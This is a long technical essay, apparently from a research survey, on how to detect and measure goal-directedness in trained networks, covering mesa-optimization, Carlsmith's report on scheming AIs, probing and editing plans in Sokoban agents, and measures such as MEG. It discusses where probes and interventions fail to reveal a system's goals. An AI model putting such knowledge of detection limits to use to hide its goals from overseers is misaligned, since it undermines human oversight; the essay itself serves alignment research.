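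They give two reasons why training might produce a search. One is compression: a list of every turn through a long maze takes up more space than a general procedure for finding paths, so a training process that favours short programs might arrive at the procedure even if it only ever used one maze. The other is a toy model of how to divide the work. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and the environment contains $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. The trained system can itself supply $x$ bits in each situation, but building a system with that ability costs $f(x)$. Each situation then receives

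$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $100x$. With ten situations, a system that does no optimization of its own gets 100 bits in each, while one that supplies 10 bits itself gets only those 10, because building it used all of $P$. With 1,000 situations, the first system gets 1 bit in each and the second still gets 10. The two are equal at $N = 100$, and the second does better above that. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it shows how a varied environment could make stored answers less effective than the system's own optimization well before storing them became physically impossible.

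"Risks from Learned Optimization" considered the networks of Wang and of Duan, which learn within an episode, the closest thing to mesa-optimization in machine learning research at the time. It reports an argument that a network which solves very different tasks without retraining must be running its own learning procedure. This is again an inference from behaviour. The paper acknowledges that checking it directly would be hard, because "optimizer" has no precise general definition and neural networks are difficult to interpret.

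### Clean and messy goals

Searching a network for its objective is easiest if the objective is separate from everything else. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this "clean" goal-directedness. The system has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its model of the world and its ability to reason about means. If training changed the contents of the slot, the same engine would pursue a different goal.

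In a "messy" system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular circumstances, so it's hard to say which parts are ends, sub-goals, beliefs or skills. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction between "messy" and "clean" systems, and he treats it as a spectrum with people somewhere in the middle. People can take on almost any task described to them, but some of their desires may arise only in certain situations, such as wanting a cookie when they walk past the jar.

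One of his examples shows how values and abilities can mix. An animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and a colleague with the same general abilities loves the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion and disgust interfere with how he handles the animals. Replacing the advocate's goal with his colleague's would also change other aspects of his performance.

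Carlsmith links messy goals to brittle behaviour of the kind that the digger wasp is supposed to illustrate. AlphaStar, a system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others. A researcher who examined its internals and found no goal slot would have shown that its goal-directedness was not clean. To conclude that it had no goal, she would also have to assume that only clean goals count, a standard people might not meet.

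A messy goal may still be open to investigation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moved through mazes containing a piece of cheese in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network pursued different goals in different contexts, and 11 of its channels (grids of activations) tracked where the cheese was. They could steer which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. They describe its goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", so an edit can redirect a goal even if it isn't stored in one place.

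### A classifier for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure how goal-directed a network is without first locating its goal. They begin with simple simulated environments and generate policies in two ways. One method picks an action at random for every state. The other invents a random reward function and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy $\pi$ counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the second method:

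$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

Computing these probabilities directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to guess which method produced a given policy. If both methods supply equal numbers of policies and the classifier gives the reward method a probability of $p$, then $G = p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and 0.8 gives a score of 4.

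A second comparison is between dense rewards, which give every state or transition some value, and sparse rewards, which give nearly all of them almost no value. The idea is that a system needs to consider distant consequences to do well when rewards are sparse. To test something similar in a language model, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. In the dense version, the model learned from every token (a word or piece of a word). In the sparse versions, it learned from only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish dense from sparse versions by their activations, and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems.

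The classifier rated the one-token models as the sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense ones. It was more than 70 per cent accurate for the dense training method. Xu and Rivera also treat preferences between whole answers as a sparse signal, and a classifier labelled a model trained on them as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy.

These results show that the training method leaves a detectable trace in the activations, but it is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera note that they cannot independently establish which models are goal-directed, and that the classifier may be detecting features of the fine-tuning process. In their small random environments, their classifiers could not adequately separate sparse from dense rewards, even though the language-model experiment relies on that distinction. In a simulated taxi game, they changed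 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They suspect that the notion of incoherence used in this check may partly explain the result.

The language-model comparison is also weak because a model that learns from one random token predicts it from the preceding text, just as it would if it were learning from every token. Sparse training does not require the model to look further ahead, so the classifier may be measuring how much feedback the model received. Even a perfect classifier of this type would show only how goal-directed the corridor agent was, not whether it was after the marked cell or the signal.

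### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers have had more success finding plans. Two studies from 2025 examine recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. Ordinary reward learning produced both networks, and neither has a built-in planner or world model.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. For each square on the board, the probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the memory contained more about the agent's future moves than a simple classifier could extract from the board. When Bush and colleagues made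 the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate. In some levels, the network planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first would not work. It also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, they edited them. If $g$ is the memory at one square and $w_k$ is the set of weights by which the probe recognises direction $k$, the edit is

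$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They used such edits to make the agent take a long route when a short one was available. Edits in the network's last layer produced the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6 per cent for a box's path. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of the same design builds its plans. Certain channels store the future path of a box or of the agent, and the network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, it puts negative values into the path. These spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the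 share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels they tested lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

A network with fixed weights can therefore re-route by revising a plan in its memory, much like the planner in the corridor. But these networks receive the whole board as input and do not have to find out by trial and error which outcome brings a reward, so they do not show how a learned update rule works internally. The edits by Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's route but not its target, since an edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mainly record where the targets are, and changing those would come closer to testing the goal.

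### Why decoding is not enough

A probe can find information that the system never uses. Suppose a designer writes the coordinates of the marked cell into the signal-scoring agent's memory, but no part of the agent's program reads them. A probe could decode the mark's position perfectly before the first try. The agent would still choose its route by its three scores, and overwriting the coordinates would not affect that choice. A trained network might carry unused information because its input contains it.

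A powerful probe might also calculate the best destination itself from the positions of the walls, even if the network had not. Bush and colleagues therefore kept their probes small and compared them with probes that read only the board. The same caution applies to language models, which Arghal and colleagues have also probed. Such controls help to show that the network has computed something, but only an intervention can show that the result affects its actions.

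Interventions can mislead too. If a network keeps two copies of its target and can follow either, changing one may have no effect. The edit might also miss the part of the representation that matters. Taufeeque and colleagues report that edits based on earlier probes for the agent's movement changed its next action as intended in 20.7 per cent of attempts, while edits to the movement channels themselves succeeded in 53.2 per cent. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Conversely, a large edit may change behaviour just by disrupting the network. In one layer, random edits made Bush and colleagues' agent take the long way about a third of the time.

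### What to look for in a system that learns during the test

For a network that learns within an episode, the experimenter could record its activations before and after the first feedback signal. Suppose each grid contains several marks and the agent ends up at different ones in different episodes. The input already shows where the marks are, so the experimenter should train a probe on the activations to predict which mark the agent will eventually pursue. If the probe succeeds only after the first signal, the feedback probably supplied the target, as proposed in the confound argument. If it succeeds from the start, the agent may have begun with a target.

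The experimenter could then edit the memory so that it represents a different mark, and block the direct route to that mark with a wall. If the edit changed only the plan, the agent might follow the new route until it reached the wall, but if it changed the target, the agent should look for another way to the new mark. The corridor agents show how the results could differ.

| Agent | What it contains before any feedback | Edit | Behaviour after the edit |
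|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-scoring | a score for each route | raise the northern score to 0.90 | goes north first, but leaves if that route stops paying |
| Arrival-scoring | the scores and a reference to the marked cell | make the reference point to another cell | learns by trial which route ends at the new cell |
| Planner | a map and a reference to the marked cell | make the reference point to another cell | searches at once for a path to the new cell |

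The arrival-scoring agent and the planner both have a target before the test begins, although only the planner can act on a new target without trial and error. An agent can therefore have a goal in the internal sense and still learn during the test. If a language model is told to make 24, the target is in its context before any reward, so finding it in the activations would be unsurprising. A more informative test would be to edit the model's representation of 24 and see whether its later attempts, after some failures, aim for the new number.

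The signal-scoring agent is harder to classify. Nothing in its memory stands for the marked cell or for the signal before the first try, but its update rule always favours routes that bring a 1. If the experimenter rewrote the rule so that each score moved towards 1 minus the signal, and then blocked the corridor, the agent would settle on walking into the wall. So something inside the agent determines which outcome it pursues. If a fixed rule counts as representing an outcome, the signal is the agent's goal on the internal view as well as the behavioural one. If it doesn't, the agent has no goal on the internal view, however many ways round the wall it finds. Inspecting the agent more closely would not settle this, because its program is already completely known. Some critics also argue that internal measures in general depend on how the researcher chooses to model the system.

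## The view that goal-directedness depends on the observer's model

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard apply this criticism to behavioural measures as well as internal ones. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a high score shows only that a researcher's formal model of an agent fits the system, and a researcher with a different model could get a different score without making a mistake. If they are right, a better experiment in the corridor could not reveal the agent's goal independently of the experimenter's model.

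### Mazes where every move is equally good

Among behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on how well the pursuit of a given goal predicts a system's actions. MacDermott and colleagues, who developed MEG, illustrate it with a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard alter this example in three ways.

The first version removes the cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as a careful search. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so again there is no difference between random and optimal behaviour. In the third, the mouse is back, but a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether or not it is trying to reach the hole.

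MacDermott and colleagues answer the first two cases by proving that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This is true, but the score can simply mean that the grid provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The experimenter can find out more by putting some cheese back.

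They consider the black hole a harder case, because whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how the researcher describes that outcome. Entering the hole from the left and from the right could count as one outcome or as two of equal value. But the score is the same under both descriptions, because each makes every move equally good, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants to reach the hole predicts its moves no better than chance.

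A second mouse creates a more practical problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse may have anticipated this reasoning. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goals hard to measure among interacting agents, but it does not imply that there is no fact to measure.

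### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

A mouse that eats some cheese might have wanted that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the granularity problem. If a goal is a list of conditions that an outcome must meet, one goal can add a condition to another:

$$S = \{p_1, \ldots, p_n\}, \qquad S' = \{p_1, \ldots, p_n, p_{n+1}\}.$$

Every outcome that satisfies $S'$ also satisfies $S$, so a mouse that always brings about $S'$ could be pursuing either. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to offer an outcome that satisfies $S$ but not $S'$. She can always add another condition to the proposed goal and face the same problem.

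With a fixed list of conditions, however, the problem is manageable. Suppose ten features, such as the colour of the mark, its position and the signal, have been present every time the corridor agent succeeded. If its goal requires some combination of them, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possibilities, but ten tests would be enough to identify the right one, provided the agent can learn about each change and goes to the cell only when its goal is available there. In each test, the experimenter removes one feature and keeps the other nine. If the agent stays away, the missing feature is part of the goal.

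The experimenter can't be sure she has listed every relevant feature. The agent might also accept either the mark or the signal, and removing only one would not reveal this. The granularity problem therefore limits how precisely she can describe a goal, but she can still test a coarser claim, such as that a mouse prefers cheese to water.

### The objection to internal probes

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids these problems. Two systems could pursue cheese by entirely different mechanisms (multiple realizability), so a probe trained on one might fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

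Rajcic and Søgaard tried to detect goals by training up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance, and the researchers conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals.

This experiment is weak evidence about agents because sorting data points is not obviously the pursuit of an outcome, and raw weights are hard to compare between networks. In a linear network with several layers, for example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. Bush and colleagues had more success with activations. They decoded an agent's plans, and editing those plans changed its route. Multiple realizability makes a universal goal detector unlikely, but it doesn't prevent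 a researcher from finding out how one network works.

The example of the mouse that looks for yellow things is a better objection to relying only on internal states. A probe might find a state that responds to yellow, but the researcher would need to know about the mouse's surroundings to interpret that state as a search for cheese. She could also offer the mouse a yellow sponge and see what it did.

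Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying AI systems in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers can observe behaviour without first attributing goals. They suggest looking for features such as persistence. But to recognise persistence, a researcher must still choose a target by saying which outcome the system keeps pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

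### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the system itself does not determine. They list four conditions for being an agent, and an observer has to make a choice about each. The last column of the table applies these choices to the corridor.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example in the corridor |
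|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | what belongs to the system | whether the stored scores are part of the agent |
| It is the source of its actions | which causal variables to consider | whether to include the training that produced the update rule |
| It has a goal | what counts as meaningful pursuit | whether reaching the mark in seven layouts is enough |
| It adapts | which changes in behaviour count | whether a new route counts, or only a new rule for choosing routes |

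An observer could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has that as its goal. Adaptation is just as open to interpretation, since a policy that responds to its input is also a fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues treat having a goal and adapting as separate conditions, although the definition they start from combines them. An agent that chooses its route by the colour of a lamp adapts its behaviour to its input, but it ends up wherever the colours lead it. The broken thermostat has a goal, on a generous interpretation, but never adapts. An observer therefore cannot infer a goal from adaptation alone.

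Inferring a goal from adaptation requires a further premise about what the adaptation achieves, for example that the agent reaches the same cell despite different obstacles. An observer could instead define adaptation as change that serves a goal. Adaptation would then imply a goal, but she would have to identify the goal before saying that the system had adapted. With either definition, the new route on try seven is evidence of a goal only together with its outcome.

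The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a passenger can be still relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. Physicists can convert one speed into the other with a formula, but Abel and colleagues have no equivalent for agency. They leave a rigorous definition of their frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work. They call the observer's choices arbitrary, but also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide those choices, which would make some frames better than others.

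### A utility function for any behaviour

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A rational agent then acts to make the expected number as high as possible. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is the next action, let

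$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system's policy takes } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As with the bottle cap's trivial objective, the system earns the highest possible score whatever it does. By this standard, a robot that constantly twitches and a corridor agent that walks into the wall forever are both perfect maximisers. Shah concludes that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, though he expects that systems that explicitly represent a utility function and maximise it would usually be goal-directed.

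In economics, Zambrano (2005) showed that if an analyst sees a person's actions but knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions is consistent with maximising some utility function. How much the analyst can predict by assuming that the person maximises utility therefore depends on what else the analyst knows.

Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to actions and entire histories. If utility can depend only on where the corridor agent ends each try, the hypothesis rules out some behaviour. For example, an agent that could reach either the marked cell or a far corner on every try, but alternates between them, cannot be maximising a utility function that ranks one above the other. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a similar restriction to final states, but notes that every policy is still optimal if all final states have the same value.

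*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the interpreter even more freedom by letting her choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. She knows the system's policy, which is how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She then imagines an environment in which a success event can occur, whether or not the system can detect it. If no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success there, she can treat the system as believing it is in that environment and trying to succeed. This environment can be very different from the real one.

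McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, every policy is equally good. They also prove, with the technical details in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that an environment can make a policy the only best one exactly when that policy is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance. To see why chance matters, suppose a system follows one deterministic policy with probability $\lambda$ and another the rest of the time. If their chances of success are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the system's own chance is

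$$\lambda s_1 + (1-\lambda)s_2.$$

This can't be higher than both $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the mixed policy is never the only best one. But for any deterministic policy, the interpreter can imagine an environment where a single departure from that policy makes success impossible.

Further perturbation tests would not remove this freedom, because the interpreter already knows how the system would respond to every input. McGregor and colleagues also prove that if an interpretation fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the system acts and receives new input. The update follows the standard rules of probability but also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, because its later actions matter only in that case. This update may not work for systems with limited memory.

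This result helps answer the confound argument, because an interpreter can describe a system that learns during a test as having a constant goal and changing beliefs. But she could also choose other interpretations, and the theorem does not imply that the corridor agent's goal is the marked cell. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge they have no way to rank the interpretations. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by saying it believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does.

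### Some descriptions predict better than others

Dennett's claim that patterns are real suggests one way to rank descriptions, by how short they are and how well they predict. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, similarly argues that describing the twitching robot in terms of a goal takes longer than describing its movements directly and predicts them no better.

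Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They consider a triangle that moves around a grid containing four balloons. An "agent" description says that it is heading for a balloon but sometimes makes mistakes. A "device" description says that it reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to the observed moves, and both were equally likely beforehand, then

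$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The odds below follow from their results.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| goes straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

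An observer can describe any of these paths either way, but the two descriptions do not predict equally well. Which one predicts better still depends on the descriptions she considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents could have only one goal throughout, the device description was better by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description was better by about 700 trillion to 1.

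The judgment here clearly depends on the observer's model, but the two observers would still have evidence to discuss. The model with changing goals gave the moves a much higher probability than either the fixed-goal model or the device model, so an observer who had started with the fixed-goal model would have good reason to change her mind.

### The corridor in a fixed frame

Suppose two observers agree that the target is to reach the marked cell within thirty moves. They treat the program and its scores as the system, with the walls, mark and signal outside it. They count each try separately, so taking a new route is a change in policy. They also agree that after four successes through the corridor, the experimenter can block any routes as long as one remains open.

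They can now test the claim that the agent will reach the marked cell within four tries of any such change. The signal-scoring agent passes, although it needs all four tries when only the southern route is open. The fixed-route system fails. An agent that picks routes at random has a $1 - (2/3)^4 = 65/81$ chance of passing, or about 80 per cent, when only one route is open, so it would probably fail at least once if the experimenter repeated the test often enough.

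If the system with a stored list of routes needs five tries, it fails this test but would pass one that allowed five. The observers chose the limit of four tries, but once they have set it, they cannot choose which systems pass.

Two observers can still describe the results differently. One might explain the failures on tries five and six by a false belief and the other by the corridor's score, but if both know the scores and the update rule, they will make the same predictions. They might also disagree about whether passing the tests is enough for the agent to have a goal or whether it must also represent the marked cell internally. But if one thinks the agent is pursuing the mark and the other thinks it is pursuing the mark's current location, they disagree about more than description, because the experimenter can move the mark and see where the agent goes.

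## How much re-routing raises the probability of a goal

A detour can have more than one explanation, and its value as evidence depends on how probable it would be under each. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of that observation if the explanation is true. Applying this rule to the corridor separates what the two sides disagree about from what they could settle by experiment.

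### One detour, four explanations

Suppose an observer knows that the program in the grid is one of four systems and thinks each equally likely. It replays a fixed route, follows a stored table of routes, learns by scoring routes according to their signals, or plans on a map. She blocks the corridor and allows a few tries. The fixed-route system cannot get round the wall. She gives the table a 0.9 chance, because it may not cover this blockage, the learner 0.8, because it may adapt too slowly, and the planner 0.95. These numbers are only illustrative. If the system makes the detour, the probability that it is a planner becomes

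$$P(\text{planner} \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.95}{0.25 \times (0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95)} \approx 0.36.$$

She then switches off the signal and puts a wall in whichever route the system is using. The table and the learner can no longer detect a failure, so she gives each only a 0.1 chance of getting around the wall. The planner can detect the wall, so she leaves its chance at 0.95.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of the detour | After the detour | Chance of getting round without feedback | After both successes |
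|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Table | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Learner | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Planner | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The first detour rules out the fixed route and leaves the other three explanations almost equally probable. Repeating the detour adds little evidence. Even if ten detours with feedback were independent tests, they would raise the probability of the planner only to 0.57, which is less than it would be after a single detour followed by one success without feedback. The ten tests would not really be independent, because a table that covers one of the experimenter's walls probably covers the next.

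The observer's starting probabilities also matter. If she knows that ordinary reward learning produced the system, she might start with 0.45 for the learner and 0.05 for the planner, and leave the other two at 0.25 each. The detour would then raise the planner's probability to about 0.08, and the success without feedback would raise it to 0.44.

The probability of a goal depends on which systems count as having one. If only the planner does, the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and then to 0.84. If the learner does too, it rises from 0.50 to 0.66 and then to 0.92. If the system fails the second test, the probability falls to 0.03 when only the planner counts, but is still 0.49 when both do. Whether the learner has a goal is the question in dispute, and further detours cannot settle it, so two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the probability of a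 goal.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The next table shows what each system would do under five changes. In the last row, the episode starts with an instruction that names the marked cell, and the experimenter later withdraws the instruction.

| Change | Fixed route | Table | Learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the route in use | walks into the wall | takes the next route on its list after two failures | changes route once the score has dropped far enough | corrects its map and finds another path |
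| Move the mark, and the signal with it | goes to the old cell | works down its list and stays with the last route | tries its routes until one brings a signal | heads for the new cell once it has located it |
| Switch off the signal, then block the route | walks into the wall | walks into the wall | walks into the wall | goes round the wall |
| Reverse the signal | goes to the marked cell | works down its list and stays with the last route | looks for a way to end up elsewhere | goes to the marked cell |
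| Withdraw the instruction | carries on | carries on | carries on while the signals continue | stops heading for the mark if the instruction supplied its target |

A test can favour one explanation over another only if they predict different results. Blocking the route distinguishes the fixed route from the other three explanations, but it doesn't distinguish those three from each other, because they all predict that the system will reach the mark. Removing the signal first distinguishes the planner from all the other explanations, by the same logic as the devaluation experiments.

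The planner and the system that replays a fixed route both keep going to the marked cell when the signal is reversed, because neither uses the signal. The experimenter can tell them apart by also adding a wall. If a system gets around the new wall to reach the marked cell, even though that cell now brings a signal of 0, it is neither replaying old moves nor pursuing the signal.

Some learners do not fit the third column. The arrival-scoring agent judges a route by whether it ends at the marked cell. With the signal off, it would keep walking into the new wall until that route's score fell, and then try another. To tell it from the planner, the experimenter would have to count only the first try after the block. "Without feedback" therefore has to mean without any information the system could use to judge its last attempt, and the experimenter may not know which information that covers.

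### Agents and devices

An observer of a real system can rarely narrow the possible explanations to four, so Orseau and colleagues instead compare two large families of explanations, devices and agents. To describe a system as a device, we specify directly how it responds to its inputs, while to describe it as an agent, we derive its likely moves from a goal.

In Orseau and colleagues' balloon grid, a device can face six types of cell and can have made any of four last moves, which makes 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, different deterministic devices. The agent family has only four goals, one for each balloon. The researchers allow each agent to make mistakes at an unknown rate $\epsilon$ and average its predictions over every rate from 0 to 1.

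Their formulas show how a small family can win. Suppose the system takes twenty steps down a narrow, empty passage that leads to just one of the balloons. For that balloon, the average over error rates is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{20}\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{21}.$$

Each goal starts with a weight of one quarter, so the agent family gives these steps a probability of about 1 in 84. The device family also covers all the other ways a device might respond to an empty cell, so it gives them a probability of about 1 in 1,771. The steps are therefore about 21 times more probable under the agent family. The agent description also allows for mistakes, but if one of the twenty steps were wrong for a given goal, the moves would be 60 times less probable under that goal.

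A system that changes direction at obstacles is not always better described as an agent. In one test, the triangle kept moving until it met a wall and then turned. The device description was better by at least 30 million to 1, because a short rule about walls predicted the path and the goal of reaching any of the four balloons did not. Someone might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not tested, so the result does not show how well it would have predicted the path.

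A simple mechanism does not always favour the device description either. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network chooses good moves without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. On their account, there can therefore be strong reason to explain a system in terms of goals even if it only reacts. This conflicts with Block's argument about the giant table.

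The choice of families is crucial for a system that learns during the test. The devices in the grid remember only their last move, so none of them could score three routes over ten tries. An observer who compared the corridor learner with these devices might well favor the agent description, but only because she had left out the explanation that the confound argument proposes.

In the general version of the theory, a device can use its whole history, so an update rule counts as a device. An agent can also start with mistaken beliefs about its environment and correct them from experience. The corridor learner therefore fits both the device and agent descriptions, and the comparison depends mostly on how probable the observer thought each was at the start.

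Orseau and colleagues also consider a device family that contains every rule a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter programs. One of those programs is a planner that takes a goal as input. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding that planner, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. As a result, the agent description can lead the device description by at most a fixed factor, however long an observer watches. A large lead over simple devices still shows that no simple reaction explains the behaviour.

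### Measuring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. MEG compares a given goal with only one rival explanation, random choice, and scores how much better the goal predicts the system's choices.

The calculation starts with a utility function $U$. An agent that pursues $U$ might be very competent or barely better than chance, so the researcher needs a prediction for each level of competence. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, she takes the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. If there is just one decision, the resulting policy chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

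$$\pi^{*}(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that it chooses the better option more reliably. Let $\Pi_U$ be the set of all these policies. The score of the system's actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*} \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

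The sum covers every decision $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first term in the brackets measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well random choice predicts it. The researcher averages over what the system actually does and uses the level of competence that predicts best.

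In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction for a cheese-seeking mouse is therefore also 80 per cent. Using natural logarithms, MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$, which is 0.28 bits in base 2. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

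MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. By Bayes' rule, each bit roughly doubles the odds in favour of the goal. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a stored table, which is not random either.

Their experiments show that the same success can be stronger or weaker evidence of a goal. They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and calculated the best policy for a goal area of one, two, three or four squares. The score for the stated goal, using natural logarithms, was 37.8 for one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 for the larger areas. Each policy was optimal for its own area, but more policies do well when the area is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of what the system is pursuing. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the moves, the score stayed between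 about 32 and 35, because the policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares.

The agent gets the same MEG score for the mark and the signal because the two always coincide in the corridor. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system's choices can affect an outcome only through some earlier event, the system scores at least as high for the event as for the outcome. The agent would therefore score at least as high for the mark as for the signal even if the mark sometimes failed to produce its signal. So a high score for the mark does not show that the agent values the mark for its own sake.

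### A learner and a habit

The measure gives surprising results for a system that has to learn. Suppose a system chooses between a left and a right arm on each of the ten trials in an episode. One arm gives a reward every time and the other never does. The rewarded arm is equally likely to be left or right in each episode, and the system starts with no information about which it is.

A learner guesses on the first trial and then picks the paying arm with probability 0.9. The first result tells it which arm pays, whichever one it tried. Before that result, the goal of getting paid gives no reason to prefer either arm, so the first choice adds nothing to the score. Each of the other nine choices is like the mouse's, but with a probability of 0.9, so the total is

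$$9 \times \left(1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1\right) \approx 4.8 \text{ bits}.$$

Now take a system that always picks left. In half of the episodes this looks like perfect pursuit of payment, and in the other half like perfect avoidance. If $p$ is the probability that a payment-seeking agent picks the paying arm once it knows which one that is, the average score is

$$9 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 (1-p)\right).$$

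This reaches its maximum of 0 at $p = 0.5$, so the goal of getting paid predicts the habit no better than chance.

If left pays in every episode, however, the results are very different.

| System | Paying side varies | Left always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 4.8 bits | 4.2 bits |
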